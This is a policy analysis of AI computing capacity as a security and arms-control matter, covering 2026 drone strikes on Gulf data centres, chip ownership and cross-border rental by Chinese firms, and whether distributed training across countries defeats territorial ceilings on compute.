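- **1 March:** Drones directly struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and another landed near one in Bahrain and damaged it. Amazon reported structural damage, loss of power and water damage from firefighting, according to Chan (2026), in *Iran's revenge*, for the Associated Press.
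- **23 March:** Drone activity disrupted Amazon's services in Bahrain again, as the company told The National (2026).
- **1 and 2 April:** Missiles hit a Bahraini telecoms headquarters that housed Amazon equipment, according to Al Bawaba's *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle's Dubai data center*. Iran claimed the strike on Oracle the next day, but DataCenterNews notes that the local authorities denied it had happened.
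- **30 April:** Amazon said repairs in both countries would take several months, as Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026) reported.
- **15 September:** Amazon gave up on restoring several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE, according to an AFP report, Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026).

Amazon itself confirmed the damage of 1 March and the permanent losses, so those are well established. The Oracle strike may never have happened.

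The first strikes disrupted banking, ride-hailing and payment services in the Gulf for more than 24 hours, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Chan reports that the effects stayed local, unlike those of Amazon's software failures, which have disrupted services around the world. By September most customers had resumed work in other regions from backups or copies, but those who had kept their data only at the lost sites could not recover it.

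Amazon plans for the loss of a building by dividing each region into at least three "availability zones", each with one or more data centres, so that if one zone fails, another can take over. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the attack took two of the UAE's three zones offline at once. The zones of a region lie within 100 kilometres of each other, which is enough separation to protect against a fire or a local power cut, but not against a military campaign. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* makes the same point about backups kept within one region.

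Dispersal among countries should do better, and a simple calculation shows by how much. Assume that an owner has all its chips in one country and a 2% chance each year of losing them to war, seizure or disaster. It then divides them equally among ten countries, each with the same 2% risk. If the risks are independent:

- the average yearly loss stays at 2% of the chips
- the chance of losing at least some of them rises from 2% to 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%
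- the chance of losing half or more falls from 2% to less than one in a million

Spreading capacity among countries therefore makes small losses more common and very large ones much rarer. But this calculation assumes that losses in different countries are independent. Drones damaged data centres in the UAE and Bahrain on the same day because both countries were within Iran's reach and hosted an American company. Ten hosts around the Gulf would protect an owner far less than calculated, and Canada, Norway and Australia would be a better set.

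AI computing capacity is also harder to replace than the services that failed in March. A bank with a copy of its records can restart on ordinary servers elsewhere, but a developer with a copy of its model still needs thousands of AI chips to run it, and other data centres may have none to spare. Haranas (2026), in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, quotes the head of an American technology company on how scarce such capacity already is. Spreading capacity among countries keeps AI services running only if the surviving sites have idle chips or can pause less important work.

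#### Would the chips have been safer at home?

Keeping capacity in the United States almost certainly makes it safer from Iran, whose drones can reach Abu Dhabi but not Texas. But Defense.info argues that the same vulnerability exists in greater concentration on American soil, a few miles from the Pentagon. Distance gives much less protection against Russia or China, which have long-range missiles, and hardly any against hackers and saboteurs. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* observes that large data centres have fixed, known addresses, so any of these attackers could find one. Some allied territory is also exposed, since Finland borders Russia and South Korea borders North Korea.

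The risk of attack on a data centre depends on what its chips are used for as well as where they are. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it attacked Amazon for supporting the American military, Haranas reports. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) blames Washington for making the Gulf sites serve its military as well as civilian customers. If that is right, a host country could reduce the danger by keeping foreign military work out of its data centres, but only if potential attackers believed it had done so. Brookings warns that data centres may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm a rival. When the site is abroad, the host country suffers part of the damage even if it has no quarrel with the attacker.

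#### Threats without an attack

An enemy can use a data centre as leverage by threatening to attack it. On 3 April a Revolutionary Guard general published a video threatening OpenAI's $30 billion Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi. According to Small Wars Journal, he said Iran would strike if the United States carried out Trump's threat to bomb Iranian power and desalination plants. Iran was trying to influence a US decision by threatening a campus in a third country. The UAE would have suffered the attack but had little say in that decision.

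Such threats raise insurance costs even if they are never carried out. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. At that price, full cover for a $30 billion campus would cost $1.5 billion, and insurers were also reducing the amounts they would cover.

Hosts can also use the chips as leverage. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that a country or bloc with even a single-digit percentage of the world's capacity could do real harm by credibly threatening to take it offline, much as oil producers can. They present this as a benefit of hosting, but it is a risk for everyone who depends on the chips. Dispersing capacity divides this leverage among many governments, whereas keeping it at home leaves most of it with the US government. That may reassure Americans, but it is what worries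 governments that want capacity of their own.

### What the two views would mean for a treaty

The CFE Treaty's "sufficiency rule" barred any single state from holding more than about a third of the permitted total. Nobody seems to have proposed such a rule for AI chips, but it makes a useful test. For illustration, take a world total of 10 million H100-equivalents, divided in the proportions of 2025:

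| Host | Capacity now | Limit of one third per host | Capacity over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7.5 million | 3.3 million | 4.2 million |
| China | 1.4 million | 3.3 million | none |
| All other countries | 1.1 million | 3.3 million each | none |

Only the United States would have to give anything up, just as the Soviet Union was the only country large enough for the 1990 rule to matter. If the US government favoured dispersal, it could let American companies move the 4.2 million chips to allied countries and keep owning them. Trump's tax would penalise those moves, so the companies would have to pay it, sell the chips or switch them off. A government that wanted to keep capacity at home would probably accept only a ceiling above 7.5 million, which would not limit any country.

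Supporters of a democratic coalition might not like a treaty's result either. They want democracies to stay ahead of China, and ceilings by country would allow this only if China agreed to count each ally separately. Under the limit in the table, ten allied hosts could together have ten times China's maximum unless the treaty also capped the total. China would surely ask for a limit on the whole coalition, like the 1990 limits on groups of states. Moving chips from Texas to Norway would then leave the coalition's total unchanged, though it would still reduce what the American government could seize.

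Smaller hosts would have their own demands. A treaty that froze shares of capacity at their 2025 levels would hold the EU below 5% just as it was trying to build its Gigafactories, and would leave Australia with almost nothing. These governments would more readily sign a treaty that set ceilings only for the largest hosts. They might agree on such ceilings among themselves without waiting for the United States, but if the United States then taxed its companies for building abroad, more of the world's chips would end up there, in the only large host without a ceiling.

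## Remote use and rental: how far control follows location

A cap on the AI computing capacity in a country does little to restrain its developers if they can rent chips elsewhere. To judge how much this matters, it helps to know where the world's AI chips are, who owns them and who uses them. Researchers have rough answers to all three, but the answers come from separate datasets that are hard to combine.

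### Capacity by country and by owner

The newest estimate by location, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, is based on customs records and production data. It puts 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Pilz, Rahman and colleagues (2025) instead list individual sites in *GPU Clusters*. Their list covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity, though they think its overall distribution is representative.

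Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

| What the figures measure | United States | China | All others | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location of known clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10% | 10–20% of world capacity |
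| Where chips sold since 2022 ended up | 72% | about 10% | about 18% | World estimate from trade and production data |
| Owner's home country, end of 2025 | at least 71% | just over 5% | at most 24% | Chips from five large makers, without smuggled ones |

The American share in the last row is a minimum because it includes only the five largest companies. Other American companies, such as CoreWeave and SpaceX, also own many chips, and Epoch AI attributes a sizeable minority of the total to unnamed buyers.

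The 72% and the 71% describe different sets of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that American cloud companies often build abroad, but its ownership figures do not show where. Epoch AI also lists large data centres with their locations, but the list covers a minority of the world's stock. In the earlier table x(i,j), of capacity by owner and country, researchers can estimate some row and column totals but hardly any of the cells.

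On these figures, ceilings by country and caps on each country's companies would both restrict the United States first, but their effects would differ in smaller countries. Buyers billed in Singapore bring in about 22% of Nvidia's revenue, but more than 99% of the equipment goes elsewhere, according to the Chinese magazine Caijing. Nvidia's invoices alone would therefore make Singapore look like one of the world's largest hosts. Much of the equipment goes to places such as Johor in Malaysia, where data centre operators' contracted capacity has grown from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300.

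The users are different again. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much capacity five leading American developers used in December 2025:

- OpenAI: 1.74 million H100-equivalents
- Google DeepMind: 1.58 million
- Anthropic: 1.19 million
- Meta's AI laboratory: 1.00 million
- SpaceXAI: 0.62 million

Together they used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, roughly 30% of the 20 million that Epoch AI estimates the leading chip designers had sold. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. An owner cap would therefore barely limit two of the three largest users on the list, and a territorial ceiling would limit them only if they could not rent in another country.

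*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) finds similar mismatches across the whole AI industry. Swiss companies hold nine of the recorded supply chain positions, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam, by contrast, has four activities on its territory and one linked to a Vietnamese company. Liu and Turobov warn that neither a company's headquarters nor an activity's location is enough to show that a government controls the activity.

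### Chips that companies could rent but not import

The best-documented cases of renting abroad involve Chinese companies, because the United States does not let them buy Nvidia's best chips. According to King (2026), *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, the United States reportedly allowed each Chinese customer to buy up to 75,000 of the older H200s in May 2026, but set no limit on how many newer chips the same customer could rent. Such rentals were generally legal until the US rule of November 2026, which requires a licence for the larger ones.

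Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, describes two cases of known size. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia for financial and scientific AI. The technology group Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion to use 15,000 B200s, which are also Blackwells. In a more recent case, Tencent is to use 6,000 GB300s in Indonesia through the British company Nscale, according to the Financial Times's sources, as summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026).

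The table converts these rentals with the CSIS figures used earlier, treating INF Tech's chips as B200s. The last column assumes 40% of peak speed.

| User | Reported | Chips | H100-equivalents | Time to perform 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | November 2025 | 2,300 Blackwells | about 5,200 | 18 months |
| Tencent | December 2025 | 15,000 B200s | about 34,000 | 3 months |
| Tencent | December 2026 | 6,000 GB300s | about 23,000 | 4 months |

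Tan mentions the argument that individual rentals are too small to matter much, since INF Tech had enough chips to adapt an advanced model but far too few to train one. The argument is fair for INF Tech but not for Tencent, which could perform more than 10²⁶ operations in a few months with either of its rentals.

The largest supplier may have been Megaspeed, the Singapore company that American officials suspect of smuggling. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) cites reports that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more, between 2023 and November 2025, and rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. How many it rented out, and to whom, is not publicly known. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, reports that Megaspeed's ultimate owners are unclear and may have ties to China.

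The most serious accusation came in July 2026, when Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, said that the Chinese developer Moonshot had trained a model on GB300s in Thailand, Caijing reports. Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, which did about as well as leading American models in several tests. The accusation comes from a rival government, so it needs more support than Kratsios's word. But it was plausible enough for BIS to start mapping how Chinese companies rent chips abroad, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

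#### How much China rents

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, of which 1.8 million are in China and 1.0 million are rented abroad. The estimate for rentals ranges from 0.6 to 1.8 million. A territorial ceiling would count only the capacity inside China, so Chinese developers would have over 50% more than the amount counted.

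King's range is even wider, from 670,000 to 9 million. The lower figure is the total of rentals that journalists and others have reported. The upper figure is everything on the world market that a Chinese company could conceivably rent, after subtracting chips that cloud companies have set aside for American developers, among others. King thinks the true number is probably near the lower figure if the reports are accurate. The cloud providers could quickly narrow the range, but when ChinaTalk asked the four largest American ones what share of their capacity serves Chinese companies, none would say.

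Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on chips in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use these chips for large-scale training, citing latency, the delay in sending data over a long distance. This seems wrong, because latency matters a great deal between chips that work on the same model, and those can all be in one building in Johor. A developer in Shanghai only has to start the job and check on it, and a delay of a tenth of a second makes no difference to a job that lasts two months. One of ChinaTalk's readers suggests a better explanation, that some training stays in China because Chinese rules restrict sending users' data abroad.

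People in the data centre business told Caijing that many Chinese companies now train models abroad and run them at home. This is a problem for territorial ceilings because training needs the best chips only for a limited time, so a developer can rent them in another country and then download the model. A low ceiling on China would limit how many copies the company could run at home, but not how good the model was.

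### Who controls a running data centre

Tencent's deal with Nscale resembles the earlier hypothetical one in Norway. The chips are American, the site is in Indonesia, the cloud company is British and the user is Chinese. If Nscale both owns and runs the chips, these parties could do roughly the following:

| Party | Stop the work | See what the chips are doing | Take the chips | Copy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
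| User (Tencent) | Its own work only | Yes, for its own work | No | Yes |
| Operator (Nscale) | Within minutes | Partly, if it monitors | No, unless it is also the owner | Often, unless the user has protected it |
| Owner (Nscale) | Through the operator | Through the operator | Yes, with permission to move them | Through the operator |
| Chip maker (Nvidia) | Slowly, by withholding support | Very little | No | No |
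| Host government (Indonesia) | Yes, by cutting the power | With inspectors or a legal order | Yes, by force | Possibly, if staff do not erase it first |
| Owner's government (Britain) | By ordering the company to | By a legal demand | Only with the host's help | By a legal demand |

The operator has the quickest control. It issues the passwords, sees how much power and network capacity each customer uses, and can end a customer's access from another continent. Cloud companies generally say they do not monitor what customers run, partly to protect privacy, but Tan notes that they are technically able to. An operator could probably tell a large training run from thousands of small requests without reading the customer's data, but it would have more trouble telling a permitted training run from a forbidden one.

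Chip owners have less control over their chips while a rental contract is running. They cannot easily give the chips to someone else, and Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have often reserved capacity for five to seven years. Loans can weaken the owner's control further. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral, so it might have ended up with the chips it was renting if Megaspeed had failed to repay the loan. Grunewald comments that it looks almost as if Alibaba owned the chips.

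A chip maker has most of its power over a site before it delivers the chips. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reported on 1 December that Nvidia had told partners in Southeast Asia it was temporarily suspending shipments after the new American restrictions. Suspending shipments can stop a site from growing, but the chips already there keep working. If a customer wants more chips, Nvidia can also press it to accept an audit, as it did with Megaspeed in 2025 at the US government's request. If Nvidia refused repairs and software updates, a site would deteriorate over months or years, too slowly to interrupt a training run.

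Only the host government can send people into the building without anyone else's agreement, but it may be badly informed. Indonesian officials might know that the site draws 15 megawatts but not that the customer is Tencent, while Nscale's accounts department in Britain certainly knows who the customer is.

The owner's government can therefore sometimes see more than the host country's government can, even from abroad. American law lets the US government collect intelligence from American cloud providers about foreigners outside the country. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer to rent in third countries because the US government has more power to gather information on US soil. If so, a chip's location matters to its users even when the connection is equally good everywhere.

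#### Terms of use and the threat to cut off

Each party with some control can also attach conditions. Operators write them into contracts, and host countries put them into law or planning permission. The United States attaches them to chips before export, which lets it set terms for Tencent, a Chinese customer of the British company Nscale in Indonesia. These conditions can conflict. If Indonesia ordered Nscale to keep serving Tencent and the United States ordered it to stop, Nscale would have to choose between losing its site and losing its supply of chips.

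A government can cut off foreign users as a sanction, but doing so has drawbacks. Tan argues that Washington can use cloud controls this way only once, because Chinese companies would respond by relying on Chinese chips. China could also retaliate, as it did in 2025 after the United States extended its export controls to subsidiaries of Chinese companies. That time it restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need. Leaving the rentals in place also lets American agencies learn something about what Chinese developers are doing. These are decent reasons to wait, but the model a government is worried about may be finished before it acts.

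Three days before BIS released the new American rule, Chinese companies were trying to secure more Nvidia capacity outside China because they feared that Washington would tighten the rules on remote use, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). Since tighter rules could cut off their access to rented chips, they probably expect to finish training first or hope that the rules will spare existing contracts.

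A user who expects to lose access can also limit the damage by sending saved copies of the model abroad. Developers already save copies regularly during training so that a broken machine does not ruin weeks of work. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second can send abroad in about 37 minutes. A complete copy for resuming training is several times larger, but it could still leave the country within hours. If Thailand then cut the power on day 50 of a 60-day run, the developer would need only ten more days on similar chips elsewhere, though those chips might be difficult to find, especially if other hosts joined the ban.

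### Tanks, aircraft and missiles

The CFE Treaty could slow an attack by keeping tanks away from where they would be used. A chip in Bavaria, however, can process a query from Lagos and, a moment later, one from Osaka without any visible movement, so a rival cannot judge how the chip will be used by its distance from the rival's border.

In this respect, chips are more like the aircraft that the adapted treaty's territorial ceilings left out, which can also fight far from where they are based. But an aircraft can be in only one place at a time, and the air force that owns it also flies it, so a foreign customer could not rent it for even an hour without the air force knowing.

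Installed chips are probably more like long-range missiles in silos than like tanks or aircraft. They are easier to count than aircraft, and like the missiles, they stay in one place and can have effects on another continent. The American and Soviet agreements on such missiles mainly limited each side's total, because moving a silo from one province to another made little difference to the country its missile could hit.

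This comparison seems to favour owner caps, but it leaves out renting. The state that owned a missile also decided where it would go, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic train their models mostly on other companies' chips. Unlike a missile, a data centre also needs its host to supply it with electricity continuously, which is why the host has so much control over it.

Remote use also has limits. Tan points out that some military applications, such as autonomous weapons and decisions made during battle, still need chips nearby. An army cannot rely on a cable to Malaysia during a war. Location matters almost as much for these uses as it does for tanks. But they may need far fewer chips than training does, so a ceiling meant to limit training might not restrict them at all.

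### What a territorial ceiling would limit

A ceiling protects against seizure equally well whether or not the chips are used remotely. If the ceiling is 400,000 H100-equivalents, soldiers could take at most that many, no matter who is renting them. The ceiling also limits how much computing the host could deny to foreign users, including any hospitals and banks that depend on its data centres.

A country's ceiling does not limit how much computing capacity an operator or its government could deny to customers. An American cloud provider might run 50,000 H100-equivalents in each of 20 countries, all well below their ceilings. If the US government ordered the company to cut off a particular customer, it could do so in all 20 countries, across a million H100-equivalents. Since five American companies own most of the world's capacity, this power may worry other governments more than anything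 a host country could do, and only limits on owners or operators would reduce it.

A ceiling is also well suited to physical inspection, because the government that agrees to it has the authority to let inspectors into the buildings, and renting out a chip doesn't move it. But inspectors who counted exactly 400,000 H100-equivalents in a country would not learn from that count what a customer in Shanghai or San Francisco is training on them.

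Territorial ceilings do little to limit how much computing capacity one developer can use. Suppose ten countries each have a ceiling of 100,000 H100-equivalents, and one developer rents all of it. Every country complies, but the developer has the use of a million. Working separately, the ten sites could each complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations in about 293 days, giving the developer ten models. If the sites could work together on one model, they would finish it in about 29 days, so the ceilings would not slow the developer down.

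## Linked data centres: whether sites in several countries can train one model

Data centres in different countries can train one model together, although the publicly known examples are far smaller than the training runs behind the best commercial models. The main obstacle is how quickly data can move between the sites. Developers can get round this by laying very fast cables or by using training methods that send much less data. Either solution weakens limits on computing capacity that are set separately for each country or region.

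### Why training needs fast links

In ordinary training, thousands of chips split each batch of text between them. Each chip calculates how to adjust the model's parameters to predict its part better. The chips then average these adjustments, apply the average to their copies of the model, and start on the next batch. Without the averaging, they would end up with thousands of different models, each trained on very little text. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, chips exchange updates several times a second.

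Sites that train one model together must exchange large amounts of data. Suppose two sites train a model with a trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, one set of adjustments is 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits, which takes 16 seconds to send over a link of 1 terabit a second. If each step takes 10 seconds of computing and the sites then wait for the exchange, the run takes 2.6 times as long as it would at a single site. If they exchange only once every 500 steps, they compute for 5,000 seconds and wait for 16, which adds about 0.3% to the run time.

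The table extends the example to a 10-gigabit-per-second link, which an ordinary business can get, and to data compressed from 16 bits per parameter to 4.

| Link speed | Bits per parameter | One exchange | Extra time, exchanging every step | Extra time, exchanging every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabit a second | 16 | 16 seconds | 160% | 0.3% |
| 1 terabit a second | 4 | 4 seconds | 40% | 0.1% |
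| 10 gigabits a second | 16 | 27 minutes | 16,000% | 32% |
| 10 gigabits a second | 4 | 7 minutes | 4,000% | 8% |

Distance matters much less than bandwidth. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre of fibre, so 10,000 km adds about 50 milliseconds to an exchange that already takes seconds or minutes. The delay would matter if the developer split the model between continents, because each layer needs the results of the one before. If data crossed between the sites 200 times in every step, the delay alone would add 10 seconds. Each site therefore normally keeps a complete copy of the model, and the developer divides only the training text between sites.

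A rich developer can buy faster links. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* plans a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 km of fibre. The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters, about 25 times as many as Kimi K3. The sites exchange their adjustments after each training step, which takes about 5 seconds. With links of 6,000 terabits a second, an exchange takes 0.22 seconds, so the run takes at most 5% longer than at a single site. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

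Neighbouring countries could build such a network too. Linking sites across an ocean would be harder, because the MAREA cable across the Atlantic carries only 200 terabits a second, according to Epoch AI. Even with the whole cable to itself, the imaginary model would need nearly 6 seconds per exchange, more than doubling the length of each step. But if the sites exchanged data only every 100 steps, the exchanges would add about 1% to the training time.

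### Methods that exchange updates rarely

Most methods for training over slow links descend from DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced at Google DeepMind. It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the text.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for H steps, often between 30 and 500.
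3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with and sends the difference to the others.
4. The sites average the differences and use the result to update the shared model. The update also carries over some of the direction of earlier ones, which works better than plain averaging.
5. Every site replaces its copy with the updated model and begins the next round.

With M sites, the averaged difference is

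Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_start − θ_m)

where θ_start stands for the parameters at the beginning of the round and θ_m for those of site m at the end. The sites exchange data H times less often than in ordinary training. In return, their copies drift apart during each round, and an average of eight copies that have drifted apart may be worse than one model trained in the usual way.

In the first experiments, Douillard, Feng and colleagues trained a model with 150 million parameters on eight groups of chips that exchanged data every 500 steps. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 15.02, better than the 15.30 from ordinary training on the same amount of text. Exchanging data every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 made perplexity only 2.9% worse. But the models were very small, even for 2023. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024) describes training a model with 1.1 billion parameters across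 continents, over links of 127 to 935 megabits a second.

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) introduced three improvements. The sites send one part of the model at a time to avoid bursts of traffic, keep training while the data are on the way, and compress each value to 4 bits. With a billion parameters and two groups of chips, the new method predicted text as well as ordinary training and exchanged 400 times less data. Over a link of 1 gigabit a second, the longest of these runs would take about 9 hours, compared with 1,097 hours for ordinary training. In simulations of a model with 100 billion parameters, keeping the chips busy 95% of the time required links of 1 to 5 gigabits a second, compared with about 300 for ordinary training.

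#### The cost in quality

Model quality falls as the work is split among more groups, but it falls less for larger models. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) measured this with models of seven sizes in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. Using eight groups raised the prediction error by 3.9% for a model with 35 million parameters and by 1.1% for one with 2.4 billion. With two groups, the 2.4-billion-parameter model was slightly better than one given ordinary training. Charles and colleagues then trained models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, and DiLoCo again did better than ordinary training, as they had predicted.

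Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) expresses these results in terms of computing power. Going from one group to eight reduces quality about as much as dividing the number of training operations by 1.5. The paper extrapolates that 10,000 groups would need about six times the operations of a single site. That is far beyond the eight groups tested, but territorial ceilings would probably involve a few dozen large sites at most.

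The newest large test comes from Google. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a central program collects updates from whichever groups are ready, without waiting for the others. If a group drops out, the rest continue, and it can rejoin later by copying the current model from another group. The researchers trained a model with 12 billion parameters on eight groups in four regions of the United States. Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), reports that the links between regions carried 2 to 5 gigabits a second and that the run was more than 20 times as fast as ordinary training over the same links. The researchers admit that this comparison is somewhat contrived, because a company planning a large run would reserve more capacity between its sites.

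| Test | Parameters | Groups of chips | Links | Quality compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023 | 150 million | 8 | Exchange every 500 steps | Perplexity 15.02 against 15.30 (lower is better) |
| Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025 | 1 billion | 2 | 1 gigabit a second, calculated | Equal prediction error |
| Charles and colleagues, 2025 | 2.4 billion | 8 | Exchange every 30 steps | Prediction error 1.1% higher |
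| Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026 | 9 billion | 8 | Exchange every 24 steps | 68.0 against 67.8 on text tests, 55.3 against 56.2 on image tests |

*DiLoCoX* (2025) reports training a larger model, with 107 billion parameters, over a slow network of 1 gigabit per second. It reports that training was 357 times as fast as ordinary training would have been on that network, with negligible loss of quality.

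Compression has limits. In Google's tests, sending 4 bits per value instead of 16 made almost no difference, but sending 2 bits raised the prediction error by 32%. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated 1,000 km fibre links and found that a small task needed 5 bits per value and could tolerate missing about 2% of the exchanges. Reddy notes that nobody has measured what a language model needs late in its training. Researchers are also still working on how to average the copies. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes a trade-off between sending less data and merging the copies well. The method in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets the copies differ after each round so that the chips spend less time waiting, and its results are comparable to or nearly the same as DiLoCo's.

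### The largest runs so far

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own data centres from communities that train a model over the internet. The companies have far more chips but have mostly linked sites that are close together or in one country. According to Epoch AI, Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among several nearby buildings. Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart, and Microsoft plans a network of large sites in different regions for the same purpose. Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks for clusters too large for one data centre, according to Shilov's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers* (2026).

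Open networks have already trained models across borders. Prime Intellect, an American company, organised the training of INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters. The participants' machines computed for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes exchanging data. The largest known model from such a network is probably Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters. Up to 20 participants at a time trained it, exchanging data every 30 steps, according to *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025). Participants could join or leave during the run and earned rewards for useful updates. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the model as broadly competitive with models of similar size trained in single data centres, but the comparison includes Meta's LLaMA-2, which dates from 2023.

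Covenant-72B learned from about a trillion tokens, or pieces of words. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that took

6 × 72 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 4 × 10²³ operations

Training Covenant-72B took about a thousandth of the 5 × 10²⁶ operations that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, the largest run it knew of in 2025. Under MIRI's draft agreement, which bans training above 10²⁴ operations, Covenant-72B would have needed approval but would not have been banned.

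Epoch AI found that the largest training runs on open networks had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, while the largest runs overall grew about fivefold. If both trends continued, the open networks would catch up in five or six years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen before 2030, because it thinks the open networks are unlikely to gather as much computing power as the largest developers use. The biggest active network it found, Templar, performs about 9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, so it would need 35 years for a training run of 10²⁷ operations. By comparison, *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) credits the first phase of a gigawatt-scale cluster with making Meta's latest models possible. A gigawatt can power about 700,000 H100s.

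Large companies matter more than open networks for territorial ceilings because they already have the chips. Epoch AI expects them to prefer single large sites as long as they can get enough power, since linked sites require more permits and engineering and have more parts that can fail. The newsletter Data Center Richness also predicts that distributed sites will supplement the largest clusters, not replace them. These forecasts assume that companies are free to build large clusters. A low ceiling in every country would remove that option and give them a strong reason to link sites.

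The need to move data within and between chips may also limit the size of a run. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, an older analysis, estimates that it makes runs of more than 2 × 10²⁸ operations inefficient if they have to finish in three months. That is 20 times the size of the forbidden run used as an example here, so it would not help enforce a treaty limit anywhere near 10²⁷ operations.

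### Running models and generating samples

Sites that only run a trained model have little need for links to each other, since different requests can go to different sites. A developer that has reached one country's limit on computing capacity can therefore run more copies of its model in another country.

Reinforcement learning is one kind of training that can be spread across separate sites. The model tries many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, and it can take up most of the chips' time. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 groups of machines over the internet to improve a model with 32 billion parameters. The machines that generated attempts used four times as much computing power as those that updated the model. The generating machines could use a version of the model a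 few steps old, so they did not have to wait for each update.

Suppose a developer uses 100,000 H100-equivalents in one country to update a trillion-parameter model and 100,000 in each of four others to generate attempts. The updating site must send out 2 terabytes for each new version, which takes under 3 minutes over a link of 100 gigabits a second. A billion words of the text sent back take up about 6 gigabytes, which the same link carries in half a second. Only one site changes the parameters, so the developer also avoids the loss of quality that comes from averaging copies of the model.

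Still, Prime Intellect trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, at a central site, presumably because that was easier. Epoch AI expects much of the computing power in future large runs to go into reinforcement learning and generating artificial training text. If so, the share of the work that needs fast links will shrink.

### What linking does to territorial ceilings

In the earlier example, a developer that linked sites in ten countries, each with a ceiling of 100,000 H100-equivalents, finished a training run of 10²⁷ operations in 29 days instead of 293. That ignored the cost in quality, which the developer would have to make up for with extra training. If M sites need M^0.195 times as many operations as a single one, which matches Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 for eight groups, the times are:

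| Countries with 100,000 H100-equivalents each | Days without any loss | Days with the estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 293 | 293 |
| 2 | 147 | 168 |
| 5 | 59 | 80 |
| 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 20 | 15 | 26 |

Charles and colleagues found smaller losses with larger models, so these times may be too long. But all the measurements come from models hundreds of times smaller than the largest ones, so the times may also be too short. Even if the loss for ten sites added twice as many days as estimated, the developer would finish in about two months, less than a quarter of the time it would need with one country's chips.

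So territorial ceilings alone cannot limit the size of a training run. They work better against a government that breaks an agreement by itself, because it can take over only the chips in its own territory. To use chips in nine other countries, it would need those countries' governments to consent or fail to notice. Allied governments could consent, and ten allies that left an agreement together could combine their allowances.

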